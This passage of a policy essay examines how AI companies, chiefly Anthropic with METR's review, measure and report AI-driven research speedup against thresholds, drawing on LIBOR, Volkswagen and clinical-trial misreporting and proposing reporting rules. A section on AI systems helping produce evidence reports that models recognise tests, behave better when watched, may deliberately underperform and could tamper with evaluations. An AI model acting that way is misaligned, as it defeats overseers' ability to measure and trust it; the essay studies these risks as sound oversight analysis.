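Neither Anthropic nor METR fixed its measure before the results existed. The July wording took effect on July 8, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report, and Anthropic already had years of scores by then. METR started work in August 2026 and was looking for a change that had begun around October 2025, so it could not have strictly pre-specified its analysis either. Both did some of what a careful clinical trial team does after changing its plan. Anthropic published its new wording and listed the change in its next report, and METR showed how the result varied across specifications. A company determined to stay below the threshold would also be unlikely to choose the July wording, because it allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold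 met on expectations alone. Calculating the multiple under both the old and new wording would have been a stronger safeguard.

The test matches real use better here than it did at Volkswagen. METR included Anthropic's unreleased models and dated each one from the day that most employees could use it, so a delay before release did not distort the series. Mowshowitz writes that an Anthropic document had put the multiple at about 1.7, and that adding the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. The added models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. It is still uncertain how well the AECI represents research. Benchmarks need tasks that someone can grade, but a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. If AI is improving more slowly at that, the AECI overstates the acceleration that matters most for the threshold.

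### Why a figure near two is not evidence of intent

An honest company can report a multiple just under a threshold, though such a figure can look suspicious, especially when a higher one would bring new duties. If a company's true multiple is rising from 1 towards 3, it must pass through 1.97, and an honest company that reports at that moment will report 1.97. METR had no threshold of its own to avoid, and its main AECI analysis also gave a multiple just below two. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone at Anthropic altered a score or chose a method to stay under the threshold.

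The public knows about the gap between the two versions of the August report only because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish its criticism. In September, while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly urging the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of the company's risk reports at first but later credited them with revealing information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

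In its August wording, Anthropic told the public less than it told its evaluator about how close it might be to the threshold. Its openness does not excuse this, but it makes deliberate concealment less likely than that a cautious company chose the more comfortable of two accurate descriptions. That choice would still count as shading if Anthropic made it because it preferred the lower figure, and the published record does not show whether it did.

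## Where the comparison with AI research fails

An AI research speedup differs in several ways from the numbers that banks, drug companies and carmakers reported, so the four precedents could be a poor guide to how AI companies will behave.

| | Quantity | Who measures it | What a threshold triggers | Physical or market check | Years from first misreporting to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
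| LIBOR | The rate at which a bank could borrow | Each panel bank | No threshold, but contract payouts and the bank's reputation depended on the rate | Partial: real loans and the price of default insurance | About 7 (2005 to 2012) |
| Bank risk weights | The likelihood and cost of default | The bank, with a model its supervisor approved | No single threshold, as required capital rises smoothly with risk | Yes, but slow: later defaults | About 6 (2007 to 2013) |
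| Clinical trials | A treatment's effect on the primary outcome | The trial's researchers, often with company funding | A "significant" result, which helps with approval and publication | Yes: the FDA can reanalyse the raw data | About 9 (1995 to 2004) |
| Volkswagen | NOx in the exhaust | The carmaker, with some repeat tests by regulators | Permission to sell the car | Yes: the exhaust on a real road | 6 or 7 (2009 models to 2015) |
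| AI research speedup | The rate of AI progress, compared with an earlier or imagined rate | The company, and METR once at Anthropic | Outside review, tighter security or a halt | Only for benchmark scores | No known case |

The figures in years are approximate. The LIBOR figure runs from the earliest requests in the Barclays evidence to the bank's settlement, although a newspaper raised doubts in 2008. The risk-weight figure runs from the start of Basel II in Germany to some of the early studies that found signs of shading. The trials figure runs from the Danish protocols to the paper that compared them with the published results. Misreporting may have started earlier in each field.

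### No second measurement

The engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars could drive the same car again and take another reading, but no one can repeat a year at an AI company without the AI. Anyone who estimates a speedup has to compare the company's actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI, and people can get this badly wrong even when they have no reason to distort the result.

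In the best-known example, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025), 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of almost 40%.

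Those AI tools are long out of date, so the trial is no guide to how useful AI is today. But it indicates how large an honest error can be. The programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI (1 ÷ 0.80) when they were working 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If a company's staff made the same mistake, they might report an uplift of 9x when it was really 6x. In the Cobb-Douglas model from earlier, with equal weights and the numbers in Anthropic's example, 9x gives a progress multiple of 2 and 6x gives about 1.7.

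This error makes the figure too high, while a company near a threshold may want a low one. The trial therefore gives companies a good reason to discount their staff's estimates. They can also choose the size of the discount, because nobody knows how far people misjudge their speed with current tools.

METR's attempt to measure how much newer AI tools help programmers showed how quickly the comparison between work with and without AI is disappearing. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

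METR considered these results unreliable and probably too low. More programmers were refusing to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who do will be less typical.

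The wording of a question can also change the answer. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Even so, an AI company could ask the same employees both questions and truthfully report whichever answer it preferred.

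METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of the missing comparison by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned people to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Another evaluator could repeat this experiment, as with an exhaust test. But it measures the gain from one model to the next on a single task, not how fast a whole company would have progressed without AI.

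The progress multiple differs from the Volkswagen case because there is no second measurement to check it against. In this respect it is much closer to LIBOR, where submitters also had to estimate something that had not happened. Of the four precedents, LIBOR is therefore probably the best guide to how hard it would be to prove that a company had deliberately skewed its reported speedup.

### Reasons to report a high figure

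A bank that is short of capital wants its risk estimates to be low. An AI company's preference depends on who is reading.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic said that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat below four. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase in code implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

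Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published the essay as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company was also urging an industry-wide pause in AI development. The same figures could attract investors and alarm governments, so it's hard to tell from them what Anthropic wanted readers to do.

About two months later, Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the company's rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, because a 4x uplift would give a progress multiple of only 1.5 with the same model and numbers as before. But someone who read only the essay would have had a very different impression of the company from someone who read only the risk report.

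Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share offering, followed on October 26. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the company's core business plan is for AI to improve itself, and that Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. According to Cotra, the statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold came in the first week of November.

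An investor could read that sentence as a sign that the plan is working. It could also be a warning, since the threshold brings new duties, and a company that kept quiet and then crossed it a week later might face lawsuits. The statement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. But reaching the threshold can be partly an achievement in a share offering, while under a safety policy it is only a burden.

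Google DeepMind has also given two accounts of its own acceleration. In October 2026 it reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed one Gemini model's unusually high score to more compute and to investment in the organisation. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview published on November 29, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

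Both accounts could be true. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so without AI the lab's progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 7. If AI keeps it at 10, progress is no faster than before, but AI is responsible for 30% of it. If AI was already a major factor, it is harder to explain why the October report credited chips and organisation for a high score, although Kavukcuoglu may have had later gains in mind.

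Firms in the older cases also had reasons to report high numbers at some times and low numbers at others. LIBOR traders wanted a higher rate on some days and a lower one on others, and carmakers wanted low CO2 values until a high baseline became useful. These opposing incentives did not make their reports honest. Such incentives would restrain an AI company only if it had to give investors and safety reviewers the same figure under the same definition, and for now it can choose a different measure for each.

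### Few companies and little time

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are too few for a bunching test, and their thresholds differ too much to pool the results. Bunching tests are useful when there are too many reporters to inspect each one closely, but three companies could be inspected individually if they allowed it. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, so the same effort at all three companies would take one person a little over a year and a half. The investigation that caught Volkswagen started with a test of three cars on a budget of about $69,000.

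Time is a more serious difference. In the older cases, exposure took six to nine years. Sixteen months passed between the university's report on Volkswagen's cars and the EPA's public notice. Anthropic wrote in June that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. At that rate, task length would double four times in 16 months, from 12 hours to 192, or nearly five working weeks.

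The measurements may also get worse during such a delay. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One reason, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that the best models could already do most of METR's tasks last winter, even after METR had expanded the set.

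How much a delay matters depends on whether acceleration leads to more acceleration. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. On that view, a discovery that takes six years is useless. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In September, he also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, but a single doubling doesn't establish whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

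METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the last date covered by Anthropic's August report, so exposure need not take years. The review was fast because Anthropic had given METR the data. In the older cases, the delay came largely from outsiders' lack of access. The emails that exposed Barclays' traders were on the bank's computers from the start, and Volkswagen knew the cause of its emissions gap while it was giving California other explanations. The precedents are still good evidence that firms slant their numbers, but they give little reason to hope that someone will find out in time.

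### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

Most speedup thresholds are voluntary, and the company that has to meet one can revise it. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and the changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. By contrast, Volkswagen could not change the NOx limit, and a bank cannot rewrite the Basel formula.

The closest precedent is the limit JPMorgan set on its own trading risk. When the bank exceeded the limit, it raised it temporarily and then approved a model that halved the reported risk of the office responsible. An AI company could do either. If it can openly move an inconvenient threshold, it has less need to distort the figure, so a series of honestly reported figures would be weaker evidence of good behaviour than under a fixed rule.

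Revisions can also improve a rule. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. Unlike a private request to a LIBOR submitter, a new version of a published policy is dated, and anyone can compare it with the previous one.

Crossing a voluntary threshold usually has milder consequences, so companies have less reason to stay below it. When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own threshold, the main consequence was outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. The duty to delay development applies in only two situations. The declaration is therefore limited evidence of what a company would report if a speedup of 2 meant it had to stop training its best model. Carmakers and drug companies faced consequences that serious, and their record may become more relevant if governments make the thresholds binding.

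### Secrets that could speed up rivals

After METR published its findings, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and repeated its earlier reasons. White described the redactions as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

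Every firm in the older cases had trade secrets. Releasing those secrets would have hurt the firm and helped its competitors, but would not usually have endangered anyone else. Anthropic's concern about speeding up other AI developers is therefore a better argument for redaction than any bank or carmaker had.

A company can let inspectors see sensitive material without publishing it. Banks show their models to supervisors, and drug companies give the FDA their patients' data, without competitors seeing either. METR saw much of the sensitive material at Anthropic and didn't publish it. A company that cites the risk of helping rivals can reasonably limit who checks its figure, but that risk doesn't justify letting nobody check it.

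Anthropic also decided what to redact, although it had an interest in how the results looked. A drug company, by contrast, cannot remove a failed primary outcome from the FDA's copy of a trial. METR reduced the effect of Anthropic's conflict of interest by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing the redacted content.

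### AI systems that help produce the evidence

An AI model may recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. METR's *Progress Report* says that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they behave better when they are. It adds that capable models may also deliberately underperform on other evaluations, and METR has started to study how well models could tamper with an evaluation.

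AI systems also do some of the measuring. For its June essay, Anthropic examined 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It asked various Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea, so the result depends on Claude's assessment of Claude. By April, the best model won 64% of the time, up from 51% in November. Anthropic cautions that the comparison wasn't even-handed, because the human's choice at these moments was known to have room for improvement.

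Outside researchers also rely on AI. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI judges to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. It called the estimates noisy and treated the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics in his analysis of Anthropic's code, but that no second person did.

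In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a much worse version of this problem, in which AI that can automate research may also produce much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments and be able to manipulate it. The policy therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have tampered with the key evidence.

If a model underperformed in a test, a company could report a low speedup in good faith, and an investigator would find nobody who had meant to mislead. The report would count as an honest error under the definitions used here, even though the error would not be random. None of the four precedents had this problem. Investigators could trace the false reports at Barclays and Volkswagen to people who had made decisions and written emails about them.

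The figure could end up too high or too low. If every model held back by the same amount, the measured rate of progress would not change, but if newer models held back more, progress would look slower than it was. An AI judge that was too generous to AI's work would make progress look faster. There seems to be no public evidence that either problem has changed a published speedup figure.

Europe responded to the Volkswagen emissions scandal with a test on real roads, where software could not detect the test by matching the car's speed to a stored curve. METR is considering a similar approach, using simulations realistic enough that a model would not distinguish them from ordinary work. It is unclear whether this is feasible.

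### The case that the precedents overstate the danger

The LIBOR and Volkswagen cases are famous because they went wrong, so we cannot infer from them how often firms misreport. Evidence from the same industries also shows plenty of honest behaviour. BMW's car met the NOx limit on most of the routes where Volkswagen's cars failed. Well-capitalised German banks did not understate their borrowers' risk, and drug trials that registered on time showed no suspicious jump at the 5% significance threshold.

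AI companies have also disclosed information that a firm trying to hide its speedup would have withheld. Anthropic showed METR a private estimate that was less reassuring than its public statement, and let METR criticise the difference. White wrote in a letter to Parliament that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest risk rating for cybersecurity. No carmaker in the Volkswagen affair volunteered anything comparable before regulators started asking questions.

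Public objections from staff may be another safeguard. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned over AI risk on September 8. Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. Volkswagen's engineers and Barclays' submitters also objected, but only internally, and the public didn't learn of their objections until years later.

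These are good reasons to expect less outright falsification than at Barclays or Volkswagen. They are somewhat weakened because a company selling shares on the promise of rapid acceleration has some reason to welcome news of it. A disclosure that pleased neither investors nor regulators would be a better test of openness.

Coxon's objection was also about the danger of AI, not a misreported number. An employee who saw a colleague invent a benchmark score would have something definite to expose, but one who believed the company had picked the lowest of several defensible estimates would have only a disagreement about method, and the company could defend its choice.

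## How to write a reporting rule for AI research speedup

None of the main AI laws requires a company to report how much AI speeds up its research. Companies decide whether to publish a figure, what it measures and when to change the method. A regulator that wanted to make those choices instead would have to settle eight questions, from what the figure measures to the penalties for getting it wrong.

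### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

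A false speedup figure could break that last rule, but only in some cases. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Faster research is not such an incident, though it could make one more likely. The law also lets each company decide whether its framework includes a speedup threshold. Anthropic's threshold is in its voluntary policy, and the company says it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so a misleading speedup figure might not count as a statement about the framework the law requires.

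New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state amended the act to match California's law more closely. Unlike California, New York is creating an oversight office with broad power to write further rules. That office might be able to specify what the quarterly summaries must contain, including a speedup figure. The law firm warns that both laws could be targets of President Trump's efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

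The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks and to disclose some information about the computing power they used, but it doesn't require them to report a figure for AI research speedup.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. On December 3 the companies set themselves a deadline of December 31 to create the internal team and hire the auditor, according to a White House statement quoted in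 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Rule | Status | Closest it comes to requiring a speedup figure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
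| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of risk from internal use; a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same, with an office that can write further rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can fine developers since August 2026 | Risk assessments and some disclosure of computing power | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
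| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor for safety controls | None |

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that Congress require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated AI research. Such a requirement could naturally include a speedup figure.

### Define the quantity and freeze the baseline

A rule could ask a company for its researcher uplift, its rate of progress compared with an earlier rate, or its rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI. Uplift is the easiest to collect, but it relies on staff opinions, and a large uplift may produce only a small gain in progress. The last is closest to what most people mean by AI's contribution, but nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. The comparison with an earlier rate is the best of the three for a threshold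 because it needs only recorded scores and dates, so two analysts using the same data and method would get the same answer.

The objection to using the rate of progress is that causes other than AI can change it. Hiring can raise it, and if ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress can hide a large contribution from AI. Anthropic considered this last case when it revised its threshold in July 2026. It decided that a company with steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

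That is a good reason to attach the threshold to the observed rate. But a company in this position would depend on AI for much of its research, and a regulator would want to know that too. Alongside the main figure, the company could report its estimate of what its progress would be without AI. If that estimate triggered no duties, the company would have less reason to distort it.

To freeze the baseline, the company would file a list of its older models with their dates, scores and test settings. It could retest an old model only if it retested the rest in the same way. The rule should also name the years that the baseline covers, as an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes that version as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The current wording refers instead to the fastest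 extended progress before AI contributed significantly, so Anthropic has to decide when AI began to contribute significantly.

That decision can move the threshold a long way. Suppose a company's fastest sustained progress was 10 points a year up to 2024 and 13 points a year in 2025. If the baseline ends in 2024, the threshold is 20 points a year. If the company decides that AI was still not contributing much in 2025, the baseline includes that year and the threshold rises to 26.

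Fixed baseline years can be hard to apply to a young company, which may have few models from before AI began to help. A regulator could calculate such a company's baseline from the whole industry's models instead. This would be less accurate for that company, but the company could not choose it.

### File the analysis plan in advance

As in clinical trials, a company could commit in writing to a specification (its benchmarks, models and formula) before it tests its next model. It already knows which specifications tend to give low figures and could commit to one of those, so the rule could also require it to run every specification it considered on past data and file the results with the plan. If five specifications gave 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1 for the previous year and the company proposed the one that gave 1.5, it would have to explain why. The regulator could also insist on the median,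 1.8.

The company's own teams can also learn from a plan which scores will count, much as Volkswagen knew from the published driving cycle how regulators would test its cars. It would help to let the checker add a few benchmarks that the company does not know about beforehand. Keeping the plan secret from the public would not solve the problem, because the company wrote the plan.

Some changes to a plan are sensible, such as dropping a benchmark after someone finds errors in its answers. The company should be able to amend the plan if it dates the change, gives a reason and says whether it had already seen the affected results.

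### Report every indicator, including for unreleased models

A single progress multiple can mislead even when a company calculates it correctly, so the rule should require other measures as well. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation and rate how easily a company could collect each one and how sensitive the information would be.

| Metric | What the company would report | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
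|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research benchmarks | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating papers | High | Low |
| 2. Comparisons with people | Results for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Tests of oversight | Share of staged sabotage attempts by AI that the company's systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How often AI deceives, cheats or sabotages in tests | High | Low to moderate |
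| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much time they think it saves | High | Low |
| 7. Major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, recorded by software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
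| 9. Defects | Share of AI-produced work with errors, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI trying to undermine the company's research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and how their performance varies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. Use of compute | Shares that go to training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Moderate to high | High |
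| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of all research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Permissions | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Most of these metrics measure how much of the research AI does or how well people supervise it, not how fast AI is improving. Compute efficiency is the closest to a direct measure of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of better algorithms cuts the compute needed for a given score to a third. If compute grows at its usual rate, doubling overall progress would require cutting it to one twenty-seventh, which is a large enough difference for an outsider to notice. However, the metric only measures how much compute a company needs to reach an old score, not how high its best model can score.

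Headcount, the use of compute and the capital share help to explain a change in the multiple. If progress doubled in a year when the number of researchers also doubled, hiring could be the cause instead of AI. If headcount was flat and AI agents inside the company used a growing share of its compute, AI would be the more likely cause. None of these metrics is conclusive by itself. The capital share, for example, rises when a company automates its research, but also when chips become more expensive.

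Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations verify the results or run the staff surveys themselves. They also warn that many of the metrics change only after automation has happened, and that AI could take over the last human bottleneck while the metrics barely change.

They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of the more sensitive metrics, possibly combined into industry-wide figures. Combined figures would protect trade secrets but could hide a company that is over a threshold. If three companies have speedup multiples of 1.3, 1.3 and 2.3, the average is about 1.6. A regulator enforcing a threshold of 2 needs each company's figure, even if the public sees only the average.

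The company should also report the multiple under every specification in its plan. It could pad the plan with weak specifications that all give low figures, so the regulator should approve the list. The data must also include unreleased models, dated from when staff could first use them. The state laws would not guarantee this, because California's public transparency reports are due only when a company deploys a model to outsiders.

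### Run the old method alongside the new one

JPMorgan halved its reported risk overnight by changing its method, which shows why the old and new methods should overlap. The rule could require a company that changes its method to calculate its speedup both ways for a year and to apply the old threshold until the year ends. If the old method gives 2.1 and the new one 1.8, the company would still have to accept the review, and readers would know that the change of method caused the drop. This would take little extra work if both methods use the same scores.

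In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to show what the old version would have produced.

Anthropic has argued against fixing tests too firmly. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the threshold. It said that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

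Much of this argument is right about tests, but it is much weaker against freezing the old scores or the definition of the multiple. Models have outgrown one benchmark after another, and Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, scoring too well for them to be informative. A rule that required the same tests for five years would soon produce uninformative results. But a company can add harder benchmarks to an index without changing what it recorded about its 2024 models.

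Flexibility also benefits the company that asks for it. In its July revision, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is a fair description, but it also means that anyone comparing two of its reports has to check whether the question changed in between. An overlap period lets the company update its methods and lets readers compare the reports.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

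Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. The accord requires the auditor to be independent, but the accounts published so far do not specify who should choose or pay the auditor.

Anthropic's policy has more safeguards. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice of reviewer. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not be an organisation that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, while the accord sets no such deadline. But the company still chooses the reviewer, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back may hesitate to criticise it harshly.

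A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund. New York already has a way to raise the money, since large developers must each pay a share of the new office's running costs. One objection is that too few people are qualified. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review, and with only two or three evaluators to choose from, random assignment would leave little to chance. A new evaluator would also need weeks to understand a company's data. A regulator could therefore appoint each evaluator for two or three years and have a different team recheck part of the work.

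The rule also has to specify what the checker may publish. California and New York let companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment publicly on whether its redactions are justified and whether the redacted material affects any of their disagreements with the company. A speedup rule could go further without revealing how the company trains its models. It could guarantee the checker the right to publish one sentence stating whether the full evidence puts the company above the threshold, below it, or too close to tell.

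Both states require companies to keep the unredacted information for five years. Misreporting in the older cases took roughly six to nine years to come to light, so a company could lawfully have destroyed the evidence by then. A ten-year requirement would be safer and would cost very little.

### Choose the trigger

Any estimate of a progress multiple is uncertain, so the rule must specify how much certainty it requires before a duty begins. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, meaning that estimates would typically miss the true value by about 0.3 in either direction. A 95% confidence interval then extends 0.59 (1.96 × 0.3) either side of the estimate.

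The duty could begin when the central estimate reaches 2, when the upper end of the interval reaches 2 (at an estimate of 1.41), or when the lower end reaches 2 (at an estimate of 2.59). The table shows how often each version would trigger the duty if errors follow a bell curve.

| True multiple | Lower end reaches 2 | Central estimate reaches 2 | Upper end reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 8% |
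| 1.5 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 62% |
| 2.0 | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 75% | Over 99% |

If the rule uses the central estimate, it rarely applies to a company whose true multiple is 1.5, but it misses a quarter of the companies at 2.2. If it uses the upper end, it misses almost none of the companies at 2.2, but it also applies to most companies at 1.5. The better choice depends on the duty. If the duty is an outside review, the upper end is better, because a false alarm takes some staff time. If the duty is to stop training a model, a 62% chance of having to stop at a true multiple of 1.5 would be hard to defend.

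The choice between the upper-end and lower-end rules also affects how carefully a company measures. Under the upper-end rule, a company with a true multiple of 1.5 can cut its risk of a false alarm from 62% to 8% by halving its standard error from 0.3 to 0.15, so it has a reason to collect better data. Under the lower-end rule, a company above the threshold benefits from imprecise data. If its true multiple is 2.2, the same reduction in standard error raises its chance of facing the duty from 10% to 27%.

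A company could also exploit the upper-end rule by reporting an interval that is too narrow. METR's interval for Anthropic left out uncertainty from the choice of models and method, and a company that left out even more would look even safer. The rule should therefore list the sources of uncertainty that the interval must include.

METR's main estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, implying a standard error of roughly 0.3. The upper-end rule would easily have triggered a duty. The central-estimate rule would not have, and the lower-end rule would not have come close. METR's overall judgement of "about 2" is too imprecise to determine whether the central-estimate rule would have triggered a duty. With all developers' models included, the estimate was 1.4. If its standard error were also 0.3, its upper end would be 1.99, just short of the threshold.

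A regulator could instead impose the duty if any approved specification reaches 2. METR's alternatives went up to 2.9, so this rule would have triggered the duty. A rule requiring all of them to reach 2 would not have, because the lowest was 1.1. With the same data, the wording of the trigger would therefore have decided whether Anthropic faced a duty in October 2026, at least under a rule that used METR's baseline and counted acceleration from all causes.

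### How severe the consequence should be

The less a company loses by crossing a threshold, the less reason it has to understate its figure. Anthropic's November 2026 declaration fits this argument, since its main consequence was an outside review. To illustrate the incentive, suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion has a true speedup multiple of 2.1 but could report 1.9, with a 50% chance of being caught and fined the maximum.

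| Consequence of reporting 2.1 | Cost to the company | Expected fine for reporting 1.9, if the maximum is $1 million | Expected fine, if the maximum is 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | $5 million | $0.5 million | $300 million |
| Halt to training | $1 billion | $0.5 million | $300 million |

With a $1 million fine, shading is profitable in both cases. With a fine of 3% of revenue, it is profitable only if the alternative is a halt. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion, or 10% of revenue, to make shading unprofitable in that case too. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, staff honesty and damage to the company's reputation, which would all make shading less attractive. It also assumes that a regulator could prove the case, which the LIBOR prosecutions suggest is optimistic.

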